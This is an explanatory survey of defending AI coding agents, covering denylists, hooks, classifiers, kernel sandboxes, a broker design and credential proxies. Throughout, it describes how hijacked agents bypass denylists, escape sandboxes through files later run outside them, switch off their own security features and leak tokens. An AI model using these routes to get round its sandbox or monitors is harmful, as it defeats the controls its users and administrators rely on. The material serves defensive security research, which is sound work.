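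On Windows, these limits are partly a matter of the vendor's policy. Microsoft decides whether to issue a security update for a reported flaw based on whether the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or feature and is severe enough. According to The Windows Club's summary of the policy, one such boundary prevents a process without administrator rights from accessing or tampering with the kernel's code and data. Microsoft explicitly does not treat the step from administrator to kernel as a boundary. Its promise therefore covers designs that assume an attacker without administrator rights, but not designs that try to contain an administrator.

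All of this assumes that the account has only ordinary privileges. Some developers configure sudo, the command that runs a program as root, so that it doesn't ask for a password. Eykholt and colleagues point out that this lets an agent install system updates, but also lets a hijacked agent change the users' passwords and keep control of the machine. An attacker who runs code under such an account can become root with one command, so a threat model that excludes root doesn't apply to that machine.

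### System prompts and runtime hooks

An adequate defence must rely only on things the attacker can't reach, and the harmful act must pass through that defence. Checks inside the agent's own process or in files the agent can edit tend to fail both conditions.

A system prompt is the text that a runtime gives the model before the user's request, and it often includes security rules such as never revealing passwords. The agents studied in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* keep much of this text in ordinary files. The rules work only if the model follows them, and text that the model reads later can override them. They don't stop an attacker who is already running code, because a script can copy Alice's files without going through the model.

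Hooks are more robust because they are ordinary programs. A runtime calls a hook before or after each tool call, and the hook can block the call regardless of the model's output. But if Alice's account owns the hook and the settings that activate it, the attacker can edit them and wait for the agent to restart. Making root the owner of the hook's file isn't enough if Alice owns the directory, because on Unix-like systems a directory's owner can normally delete the file and put another in its place.

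Suppose Alice's administrator fixes this by putting the hook and its settings in a directory that only root can change. The hook still checks only tool calls. It can approve or refuse a command that runs the project's tests, but once the test program starts, it makes system calls directly to the kernel, bypassing the runtime. Protecting the hook from tampering therefore meets the first condition but not the second.

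### Command denylists

A denylist is a set of patterns for commands that the agent must never run. Most coding agents combine one with a list of allowed commands and ask the user, or sometimes a second model, to decide on the rest. *One Goal, Many Commands* treats the denylist as the most important part because users approve 93% of the requests they see. It measured how often denylists block what they seem meant to block.

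The researchers collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode (an open-source coding agent). They considered seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. For each command on a standard Linux installation, a language model read the documentation and proposed ways to use the command to perform one of these operations. The researchers then ran each proposal in a sandbox on a marked file and checked the result. If a proposal failed, the model received the error message and had up to five attempts to fix the proposal. The researchers counted a denylist as incomplete for an operation if it blocked at least one command that performs the operation but missed another.

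By this measure, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete, depending on the operation. Popular projects sometimes had lower rates, but at least 44.4% of the lists were incomplete in every group of projects. The list that Anthropic built into one mode of Claude Code also had a gap, which the researchers reported to the company.

They tested three explanations for why commands were missing from the lists. Less widely installed commands were more likely to be missing, which suggests that list authors don't know them. Commands with several uses were also missing more often, from a median of 664 lists against 281 for commands with a single use, perhaps because list authors wanted to keep them available for harmless work. The third explanation, that list authors overlook commands whose dangerous use is obscure, was wrong, since most of the missing commands had that use in their short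 everyday documentation.

Completing a list so that it blocks reading a file would mean adding 217 commands on average, many of which have legitimate uses.

Some of the incomplete lists may have done what their authors wanted. The researchers inferred each author's aim from the commands on the list, and someone who bans one way of deleting files may only want to prevent a common accident. But the search covered only single commands and file operations. It would have missed combinations of commands and anything involving the network, so the true number of gaps is probably higher.

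Allowing only approved commands is stricter, but it can fail for the same reason. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested permitted only a short list of commands and also banned risky options and output redirection. The testers got in through little-known features that let several of the permitted commands start other programs.

Even a perfect denylist wouldn't stop the unprivileged attacker, because its patterns match the text of commands, and the attacker's program can read or delete a file without issuing a command. The study's figures are for a weaker attacker, who has to go through the agent.

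### Four open-source agents

In May 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compared four agents that run on a user's machine and accept add-on skills. OpenClaw is a popular general assistant, IronClaw is a security-minded reimplementation of it, and Nanobot is deliberately small. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container. The researchers checked each agent for equivalents of nine operating system protections, including process isolation, sandboxing, network filtering and tamper-resistant logs. No agent had them all, and none had anything like process isolation, because the output of every tool goes into the same context, where it can influence the next tool call.

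They then tried 16 attacks, each delivered through a chat message or a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which they reset after every test, and a monitor in the kernel recorded what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded, out of the total that applied.

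| Type of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a command or download and run code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross from one user or skill to another, or alter the agent's memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Send unwanted messages or web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
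| Tamper with logs or evade the audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The third row shows the largest differences, and sandboxing explains most of them. OpenClaw doesn't sandbox its main session by default. It usually runs with all of the user's privileges and can edit its own program. Eykholt and colleagues observe that an injected instruction could therefore, in principle, make it switch off its security features. One of the 16 attacks removed protections from OpenClaw's code, and they stayed gone after a restart. The same attack failed against the other three. NemoClaw, for instance, stores its configuration in the container's image, where the agent can't change it. Nanobot's zero was recorded after the researchers turned on its sandbox, which works only on Linux and is off by default.

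Most of the attacks ran on one open-weights model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, while 6 of 12 still did against IronClaw. They conclude that the agents' design matters more than the choice of model, and note that they hadn't reworded the OpenClaw attacks for GPT-5.5. But the drop from 16 to 5 suggests that a more cautious model helps considerably against an attacker who has to work through the model. It doesn't protect against code that is already running, which could do everything in the third row to an unsandboxed OpenClaw without going through the model.

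### Which attackers these checks still stop

Developers can fairly reply that most problems don't come from an attacker who is already running code on the machine. Agents make mistakes, and many attackers can only plant text that the agent might read and act on.

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, tested simple safeguards against unsafe behaviour by an agent using GPT-5.1. The agent had tools for files, shell commands, web requests and automated build jobs. Goel first ran each of four scenarios ten times without safeguards. The agent used the shell unnecessarily in 40% of runs in one scenario, followed instructions hidden in a project's files in 90% of runs in another, and exposed secrets in every run of the other two. Goel then added one light safeguard to each scenario, such as a list of permitted tools or a filter on the text the agent read, and unsafe behaviour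 fell substantially. Because there were only ten runs per condition and the safeguards were chosen to fit each scenario, the experiment can't show how well they would work against an attacker who adapts, but it does support using them against accidents.

System prompts mainly help prevent honest mistakes. They also offer some resistance to planted text, but how much varies a lot between models, as the earlier experiment with warnings showed.

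A denylist can catch a careless command to delete a directory, and it can stop an attacker who plants text without knowing what is on the list. It is unreliable against anyone who chooses the commands and has read the list, which is public in many projects. It may also become less reliable against accidents as models improve. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the gaps in denylists at a cost of $25, and an agent that keeps trying to finish its task after a command fails could find some of them by itself.

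Hooks can do more when the agent's tools are narrow. If an agent can only read one project tracker and post comments there, a hook that inspects each call can check every action before it happens, and it can stop even an attacker who chooses every call. Once the agent has a shell or can run a project's tests, the hook is useful mostly against mistakes and unsophisticated injections.

One of Goel's measures is to remove secrets from the environment before the agent starts. Unlike the others, it doesn't rely on a check that the attacker could bypass, so it can help even against arbitrary code, as long as the code can't read the same secret from a file or another process.

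## Confinement enforced by the operating system

Removing a secret from an agent's environment puts it out of the code's reach, and the kernel can do the same for many other resources. It normally gives every process Alice starts the same permissions, but it can place extra restrictions on some of them, usually without root. An agent runtime starts a new process, restricts it, and only then lets it run the model's command. The process can't lift the restrictions, and every program it starts inherits them, so they also apply to hostile code inside a test suite, which the runtime's own checks would miss.

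### System-call filters and file rules

Seccomp, part of the Linux kernel, limits which system calls a process may make. The first version, from 2005, allowed only four: reading from files the process already had open, writing to them, returning from a signal handler, and exiting. Developers can now write their own filters, as those of OpenSSH and Chromium have done. A filter can forbid a whole kind of call, such as the one that attaches to another process, but it can't allow one file and forbid another, because the file's name is in the process's memory, which the filter can't read.

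Landlock, a newer part of Linux, lets a process declare which directories it needs to read or write, and the kernel refuses access to the rest. Recent versions can also restrict TCP connections and some communication between processes. Landlock grants access to whole directories, so it can't allow access to a project folder while blocking one file inside it.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that combines kernel-enforced rules with a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The kernel enforces every rule that the developer can fix in advance, such as which directories a command may write to. Other checks can only be made while the program is running, such as whether it is connecting to a permitted host. For these, seccomp can pause the system call and notify the supervisor.

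A program can bypass a supervisor that reads a connection's destination from the program's memory, approves it and lets the call continue. The kernel then reads the destination again, and another part of the program may have changed it in between. Sandlock's supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. It can also inspect the name of a command, but Wang and Zheng warn that a hostile program can rename or rewrite any tool. They suggest using such observations only to tighten the kernel's rules, for instance by cutting off the network once installation ends and the tests begin.

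Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. It depends on the kernel, the supervisor and the agent runtime. An attacker who took over the runtime could start a command without the sandbox.

On macOS, a Seatbelt profile can restrict access to files, network connections and the starting of other programs. Its rules can match patterns in file names, so a profile can allow access to a project folder but block any file called .env, where developers often keep passwords. Apple has deprecated the interface for custom profiles, but coding agents still rely on it. The defence depends on the macOS kernel being secure and the profile being written correctly.

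### Namespaces and containers

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the file system, the network or the list of running processes. A command in an empty network namespace has no connection to the outside, and Alice's home directory may be missing from a command's own view of the file system. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code and Codex both use on Linux, sets up these namespaces for a single command. A container adds its own copy of the system's files and usually control groups, which cap the memory and processor time that its processes can use.

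Agents can run dozens of commands a minute, so a sandbox's start-up time matters. Wang and Zheng report start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 30 for bubblewrap and 6 for Sandlock.

Containers share the host's kernel, so their isolation depends on it as much as Landlock's does. It also depends on which host resources the container is given. Anthropic warns against giving a sandboxed command access to Docker's control socket, because a program that can control Docker effectively has access to the host.

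### A separate account for the agent

A designer can also run the agent's commands under a separate account, as OpenSSH does with its network process. Codex does this on Windows, though Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI first tried to avoid it. In the first prototype, commands ran under the user's account, but Windows also checked the permissions of a second, artificial identity before allowing any write. This limited file changes well. However, the prototype could restrict network access only by setting environment variables that pointed programs to a dead address, and a hostile program could ignore them.

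Windows Firewall can block a user's traffic, but it couldn't distinguish the restricted processes from that user's other processes. OpenAI therefore created two new accounts, one with a firewall rule that blocks outgoing connections and one without. The setup program needs administrator rights to create the accounts and the rule. The defence depends on the kernel, the firewall and that setup program.

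A separate account doesn't automatically hide Alice's secrets. Codex is supposed to read whatever Alice can read, so its setup program gives the new accounts read access to her profile folder. Code in those accounts could still read her publishing token, although code in the offline account couldn't send it anywhere directly.

### The gap between names and objects

Even if the kernel enforces every rule correctly, a rule may apply to the wrong object. Commey traces many attacks on coding agents to checks that approve a name, such as a path or a command, before another step determines which object the name refers to.

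The simplest case is a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, so a program that opens config.txt may actually open .env. In one disclosed flaw, six coding assistants wrote through a link in the project to a file in the user's home directory, and their approval windows showed only the link's name. Commands can also do more than they appear to do. One agent allowed a Git command that displays past changes, but an option of that command can write a file. An attacker could use that option to change the project's Git settings so that the next routine file comparison would run a program named in them.

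Even a careful path check can fail if an attacker replaces a directory with a link after the check but before the file is opened. Agents make this old problem worse because they can follow an attacker's instructions to create the misleading names themselves.

### Zero-Trust Agent Cells, step by step

Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, tries to close these gaps for an agent whose runtime the attacker already controls. The agent runs in a cell, a Seatbelt sandbox whose only way out is the local socket to the broker. Even its messages to the language model go through the broker. Suppose the project contains the link from config.txt to .env, and the hijacked agent asks to read config.txt. The broker handles the request in six stages:

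1. It checks the request's signature, and rejects requests more than 30 seconds old as well as any it has already seen.
2. It resolves the name by following the link to .env, and notes the number that the file system uses internally for that file.
3. It decides, based on the resolved file, whether to allow the request, refuse it or require approval. The default policy has 26 path rules, and one of them requires approval to read .env.
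4. It holds the request for a human reviewer, who sees that the agent wants to read .env. The approval applies only to that file.
5. It executes the request by walking to the file one directory at a time. It refuses any link on the way and checks that the file it reaches has the number it noted earlier.
6. It records the result in a signed log, where it also recorded the authorisation before acting.

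This works for a single file, but a Python script can open any number of files once it is running. The broker therefore translates its path rules into a Seatbelt profile for every program it starts, so the kernel enforces the same policy on it. The translation must reverse the order of the rules because the broker applies the first matching rule and Seatbelt applies the last.

The profile is deliberately stricter than the broker. A running program cannot request approval, so the profile refuses whatever the broker would hold for review. It also blocks network access, the broker's socket, the creation of new processes, and the execution of programs outside the running program's own set of tools. Git has further restrictions, including 14 fixed settings that override the project's own. When Commey compared the broker and the profiles on 52 combinations of path and access, they differed on three,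 all by design.

### What the evaluation found

Commey wrote 74 attacks and ran them against several setups. Scripts sent the requests, since the threat model already assumes that the AI model obeys the attacker. The test program judged success by the actual effect, such as a planted secret arriving at a server, not by what the broker reported.

The simplest defence was an allowlist of tools, paths and hosts. A second setup added a command sandbox modelled on those in existing agents. Programs in the sandbox could read anything but write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they had no network access. Commey also tested the broker without the cell. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, with those held for review in brackets. With no defence, every attack succeeded.

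| Type of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker without cell | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
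| Direct action by the agent's process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13) | 2 (14) |

The full design blocked the other 58. Both attacks that got past it disguised a secret inside traffic to a permitted server. Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced incidents that researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist failed to stop any of these ten, and the allowlist with a command sandbox failed to stop six. The full design blocked seven and held three.

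The broker without a cell stopped nearly everything that went through it, but it stopped none of the ten direct attacks because the agent's process could bypass it. The broker alone therefore fails the second condition for an adequate defence.

Commey then removed parts of the full design to see which of them mattered.

| Part removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
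| Path rules in the programs' sandboxes | 7 |
| Deciding on the resolved file | 5 |
| Authentication | 3 |
| Strict limits on network destinations | 3 |
| Rejection of repeated requests | 2 |
| Search for secrets in web addresses and headers | 2 |
| Sandboxes around programs | 2 |
| Tying approvals to the resolved object | 2 |
| Extra restrictions on Git | 1 |
| Sandboxes around programs and Git restrictions | 5 |
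| Step-by-step path walk | 0 |
| Ban on creating processes | 0 |
| Path walk and ban on creating processes | 1 |

The path walk and the ban on new processes each block an attack that swaps a directory for a link at the right moment. The attack worked in all ten repeated trials when both defenses were removed, and never when either was in place. The approval requirement has the largest number in the table, so the result depends heavily on a careful reviewer. A reviewer who approved everything would let through most of what the design now holds back.

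The restrictions also interfere with ordinary work. The full design completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight requests for approval, and 4 of 7 longer workflows. The allowlist, with or without the command sandbox, completed them all. The failed workflows involved creating a Python virtual environment (a separate set of packages for a project), running a build that starts other programs, and using a form of Git commit that the design doesn't support. Many build tools start other programs, so the build failure would affect a lot of real projects.

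Speed is less of a problem. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker writes to disk to guard against replays. The design added 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to the running time of the programs Commey measured. However, the broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running program delays every other agent that shares the broker.

### How far the result extends

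The gap between 56 successful attacks and 2 overstates how much better the design is than current products. Twenty-one attacks forged requests, misused approvals or acted directly from the agent's process, and the allowlist setups had no way to stop them. In the other four categories, 35 of 53 attacks succeeded against the command sandbox and 2 succeeded against the full design. The imitation sandbox also lacked the protected files that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now have inside a project, so those products would probably stop some of the attacks that succeeded against it.

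Commey wrote both the design and the suite of attacks used to test it, and the suite can't cover every misleading name. While building the suite and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the design that the existing attacks hadn't detected. Seven were gaps between a name and the object it refers to. In one, a script wrote a file into an ordinary folder and then gave the folder a name that the policy protects. Commey fixed all eight but reports that extending the suite kept revealing new aliases.

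The result assumes that the kernel and Seatbelt work. Commey excludes escapes from either and didn't test Seatbelt for them. An attacker with root could replace the broker or change its policy, so the design's guarantees don't cover such an attacker.

This confinement also protects only against code inside the cell or in a program that the broker started. If Alice runs a malicious install script in her own terminal, the script runs outside both as an unprivileged attacker. The ten direct attacks on the broker without a cell show that such code could, for example, read Alice's private login key, approve its own commit and erase the log. Moving the broker to a separate account would protect its records from the script, but not Alice's own files.

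The prototype runs only on macOS. A Linux version would need a way to hide individual files inside the project, which Landlock lacks. Commey suggests giving programs a view of the project without those files, or using a supervisor like Sandlock's.

### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

Most of the seven sandbox escapes mentioned earlier relied on a file that another program later ran. This is possible because a sandbox restricts particular processes, and those restrictions don't carry over to the files they write. Suppose the agent may write anywhere in Alice's project and adds a task to the code editor settings stored there. When Alice next opens the project, her editor runs the task with all of her permissions, because the editor is outside the sandbox.

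The security company Pillar Security found those escapes in Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded the findings about its products, while other vendors released patches.

Containers can also be bypassed through what they share with the host. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, AI agents built and attacked seven versions of a container runner for agent-written code. No attack broke out of the container itself, but across all versions, nine serious attacks worked through something the host shared with the container. The first version passed all 52 of its scripted escape tests despite having four serious flaws, including that the host ran an installation script the agent had edited. The final version passed 200 tests, and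 the attackers found no further serious flaws.

The usual remedy is to stop the agent from writing files that other tools execute. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the commands run inside it from changing Claude Code's settings, editor settings, shell start-up files and Git hooks (programs that Git runs automatically). Commey's policy has similar rules. Some tools identify a folder by its contents, not its name, so the rules protect the files that make a tool treat a folder as something to run.

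Such lists need constant maintenance, and they can't include everything. Alice wants the agent to edit her tests and build scripts, which she will run later. Commey concedes that only a review of these changes can protect her. Alice could also run the tests in a sandbox, which would limit the damage if the review missed something.

Users can weaken a sandbox through its settings. Claude Code lets them exempt commands that don't work in its sandbox, such as Docker Compose, which starts containers according to a file in the project. Anthropic warns that the agent can write that file and then run the exempted command with the user's full access.

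### What coding agents enforce by default

At the end of 2026, widely used agents differ in whether the operating system confines them by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox around Codex's commands that is on by default. Cursor and the code editor Zed also turn one on by default. Claude Code includes a sandbox, but the user or an administrator has to switch it on.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | What a sandboxed command can do by default |
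|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October 2026) | No | Read almost anything, write to the project and a temporary folder, connect to hosts that the user or a classifier approves |
| Codex (May 2026) | Yes | Read almost anything, write to the project and temporary folders, no network |
| Cursor (August 2026) | Yes, for shell commands that work inside it | Read and write in the project except protected files, no network until settings allow it |
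| Zed (August 2026) | Yes, for the terminal and web-fetching tools | Write to the project except Git's own folder, no network |

Claude Code relies on a classifier, a separate model that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that this classifier would be the default on most subscription plans from 14 August. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted, while the testers caught 13.6%. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

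These are good results for a check on mistakes and planted text. But like a hook, the classifier checks a command before it runs. Once it has allowed a command that runs tests, it can't restrict code hidden in them, though an operating system sandbox can.

Cursor combines the two approaches. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, and other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can. A classifier handles the rest and can approve commands that need full system access. *Cursor Docs* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) reports that Cursor now describes the allowlist and the classifier as best-effort guardrails rather than hard security boundaries.

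Some of an agent's actions can run outside the sandbox even when it is on. Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands, so its file tools, hooks and local tool servers run outside. By default, it runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, and on Windows the sandbox is available only when the user runs Claude Code inside the Linux subsystem. When a sandboxed command fails, the model can request to retry it outside. Codex also lets its agent request to leave the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a profile that removes the restrictions altogether.

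Company administrators can close some of these gaps centrally. They can force Claude Code to stop if its sandbox can't start, and can forbid retries outside the sandbox. In September, GitHub (2026) introduced a preview that lets administrators set the sandbox policy for its Copilot agent in JetBrains code editors.

For Alice's publishing token, the default network rule matters more than the file rules. Codex's sandbox lets the attacker's code read the token but gives the code no network connection to send it. Claude Code's sandbox, when enabled, also lets the code read the token unless Alice lists the file as protected. After reading the token, the code could try to send it through any host she has approved.

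## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Blocking the network can stop hostile code from sending out Alice's publishing token, but many agents need the network to do their work. Keeping the token where the code can't read it is more dependable. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker wants a copy of the credential or only needs a service to accept a few requests.

### Theft and use in place

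An attacker can steal a credential by copying it for use elsewhere, or use it in place by making software on Alice's laptop act with it. With a copy, the attacker can wait, sell it, or keep using it after Alice has removed the malware. Use in place requires code on the laptop, and each request has to go through software that may limit or record it. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard for protecting logins, counts forcing malware to act locally as progress because that makes it easier to detect. Still, use in place may be all the attacker needs, since publishing one malicious version of Alice's library takes a few seconds.

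Code that runs as a file's owner can steal any bearer credential in the file, such as Alice's publishing token. Encrypting the file doesn't help much if the agent can decrypt it unattended, because the attacker's code can usually follow the same steps. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that a hijacked model can also leak a token it has seen by repeating it in a tool call or a log.

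Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone can't reliably prevent the theft of browser cookies on any operating system. That is true of secrets the browser has to hold, but a broker running under a separate account can still protect a secret from unprivileged code.

### Credentials stolen from developers' machines

In the Nx attack of August 2025, attackers both stole credentials and used them in place. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), malicious versions of this build tool searched developers' machines for credentials and uploaded them to public repositories created in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The earlier figures for this attack, 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, match those in GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025). The number of machines is approximate because GitGuardian counted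 repositories that held at least one secret and treated each as one compromised machine.

About half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them. Two days after the first uploads began to spread, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, exposing another 82,901 secrets. GitGuardian thinks the attackers did this entirely through GitHub's API. If so, removing the malware from the victims' machines would not have stopped them.

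On 366 machines, the malware prompted the victims' AI tools to search for secrets and write an inventory of them, but only 95 machines produced the inventory. GitGuardian attributes some of the failures to models refusing the request.

The Shai-Hulud worm followed a few weeks later. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 more in November.

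Another wave in August 2026 compromised over 400 packages. Elastic's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that this version looked for more than 300 kinds of credential, including those for Claude, Codex and Cursor. When it obtained a suitable GitHub token, it also added start-up commands for Claude Code and the editor VS Code to the projects it could reach, so opening one of those projects could infect a developer's machine.

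Tool servers put still more credentials on developers' machines. These programs connect an agent to services such as GitHub, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, used a language model to analyse the README files of 5,205 repositories. The model classified 88% of the servers as needing credentials and 53% as relying on fixed keys or access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access. Of the API keys (secrets that give a program access to a service), 79% reached the server through environment variables.

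These percentages are rough. About 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real server, the model couldn't classify the credentials of 26.4% of servers, and Skverer doubts the 88% figure. Skverer's employer, Astrix, also sells products for managing such credentials. But the gap between fixed keys and OAuth is probably too large to be explained by classification errors.

Astrix released a tool that fetches a server's key from a vault and puts it in the server's environment variables. This takes the key off the disk, but on Linux an attacker's code running as Alice can usually still read those variables.

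### Short-lived and narrow tokens

The weakest remedy leaves the token where the attacker can copy it but makes the copy less useful. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, which lets a tool server obtain short-lived tokens with limited permissions. But many of the services behind these servers don't support OAuth, so users still supply long-term keys, often in insecure configuration files.

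Narrow permissions would have stopped the 2026 worm from spreading through many of its victims. Elastic found that the worm republished packages only if it had stolen an npm token that could both write packages and skip two-factor authentication. Without such a token, it would still have stolen the victim's other credentials.

Short token lifetimes help less against automated attacks. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who buys it the next day, but a worm can use it immediately. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, lists short-lived publishing credentials among the usual starting points for such worms. Attacker code that stays on the laptop can also copy each new token as it arrives.

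### A proxy that adds the secret

A proxy can keep the token away from the agent altogether, as Alice's publishing broker did. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy checks it, adds the credential and forwards it. The proxy has to run under its own account, in a separate container or on a separate machine.

In CapSeal, designed by Jin and colleagues, the agent asks a broker for permission to make a particular kind of request. The permission might cover only POST requests to one path on one host, with a body in a fixed format. The broker checks each request against these limits, rejects any login header the agent has added, and only then inserts the key. It also removes credentials from the reply. For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself. Jin and colleagues chose this over signing login requests for the agent, as ssh-agent does, because it is hard to control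 how a signature is used.

One experiment tested whether hostile prompts could make an agent reveal an API key. Two setups that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, while the CapSeal broker never did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request. The experiment couldn't show whether the broker's limits prevented the agent from misusing the key without revealing it, because neither unprotected setup made a forbidden request either.

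A similar test in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) ran 16 probes from inside a sandbox. A program there could make authenticated requests to GitHub, but the researchers found no credential in its requests, its 20 environment variables or the 12 file locations they searched.

The attacker can still send requests through the proxy. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes an architecture for healthcare, acknowledges that someone who compromises the agent gains access to the proxy, though not to the keys behind it. Its proxy limits the rate, destination and size of the agent's requests. The list of permitted requests also matters, because if the proxy let Alice's agent create new access tokens, the attacker could request one and take it from the reply.

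The attacker also must not have another route to the same service. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts its proxy on a separate machine and ranks three ways to prevent a bypass. The weakest is to check the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the proxy's. A stronger one is to make the proxy the network's only exit. The strongest is to store secrets only on the proxy and have the agent refer to them by name, so a tool that bypasses the proxy has no secret to use.

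*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) likewise limits its guarantee to deployments where every credential and connection that could produce a protected action goes through its checks. Under that condition, the system blocked all 44 attacks submitted by a fully compromised agent and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. It doesn't detect routes to protected actions that the administrator has forgotten, such as an old token in a backup.

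### Tokens bound to a key

A proxy usually still holds a bearer token, which root could copy. Under IETF's *OAuth DPoP* (2023), an internet standard, the token isn't enough by itself. The service ties the token to a public key, and the client has to sign a short proof for each request with the matching private key. The proof specifies the request's address and type, so it can't authorise a request with a different address or type.

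This protects against an attacker who intercepts only the token. If the private key is in a file beside the token, an attacker can copy both. Even if the software prevents the key from being copied, code running inside the client may be able to sign with it. That code could also sign proofs in advance and send them elsewhere with the token, unless the service requires each proof to include a fresh random value.

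Security hardware offers stronger protection for the key. Most recent Windows computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Apple's have a Secure Enclave. Either can create a non-exportable key and sign with it without releasing the private part, even to the kernel.

Chrome uses this hardware to protect browser logins. When Alice logs in to a supporting website, Chrome creates a key pair in the hardware and sends the site the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies, which last ten minutes in an example from W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*. To get a new cookie, Chrome has to sign a random challenge from the site. Signing every request would be too slow, since a TPM signature took a median of 200 milliseconds in Chrome's studies. A stolen cookie therefore works for only a few minutes, because the thief can't renew it on another machine.

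Ackerman and colleagues report a significant fall in session theft among protected logins, but give no figure. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the feature would be on by default for its business customers using Chrome on Windows.

W3C's draft warns that any program running as the user will probably still be able to get signatures from the key. Malware that is already present when the user logs in can also register its own key, which it can use anywhere. Websites can also make mistakes. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two bugs that silently turned protected sessions back into ordinary bearer sessions.

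### Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, from November 2026, combines hardware keys with limits on what an agent may do. It is modelled on passkeys, the hardware-backed keys people use to log in to websites. With a passkey, the browser includes the identity of the site it is connected to in what the key signs, so a fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. Agents can't use passkeys because each login needs a human gesture.

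In Ganesan's design, a daemon (a background program) controls the agent's keys and runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. The agent runtime takes the site's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the daemon, so a hijacked model can request a login but can't choose the address that the signature covers. This protection depends on the runtime. Ganesan trusts the runtime, but an unprivileged attacker could alter it if Alice owns its program files.

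The design has four kinds of key. Alice uses her ordinary passkey for approvals. The daemon has a key that identifies it, a separate credential key for each combination of agent and service, and a key for signing records of the agent's actions. Because the credential keys are separate, a signature for GitHub is useless at npm.

Alice signs a mandate that states what each credential may be used for. It lists the permitted services, actions and resources, the actions that need fresh human approval, and an expiry date. If the agent hands part of a task to another agent, the second mandate can only be narrower. A routine login then takes four steps:

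1. The agent asks to perform an action, and the runtime supplies the service's address.
2. The daemon checks that the mandate allows the action and hasn't expired.
3. The security hardware signs the address, the action, a fresh challenge from the service, a counter and a reference to the mandate.
4. The service checks the signature and the mandate for itself, then issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

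The signed statement also includes an assurance level, which tells the service how well the key is protected:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| AL0 | The key exists only in software |
| AL1 | The operating system protects the key without separate hardware, or the agent relies only on an identity from its cloud provider |
| AL2 | Dedicated hardware such as a TPM or Secure Enclave holds the key, but doesn't isolate the agent's software |
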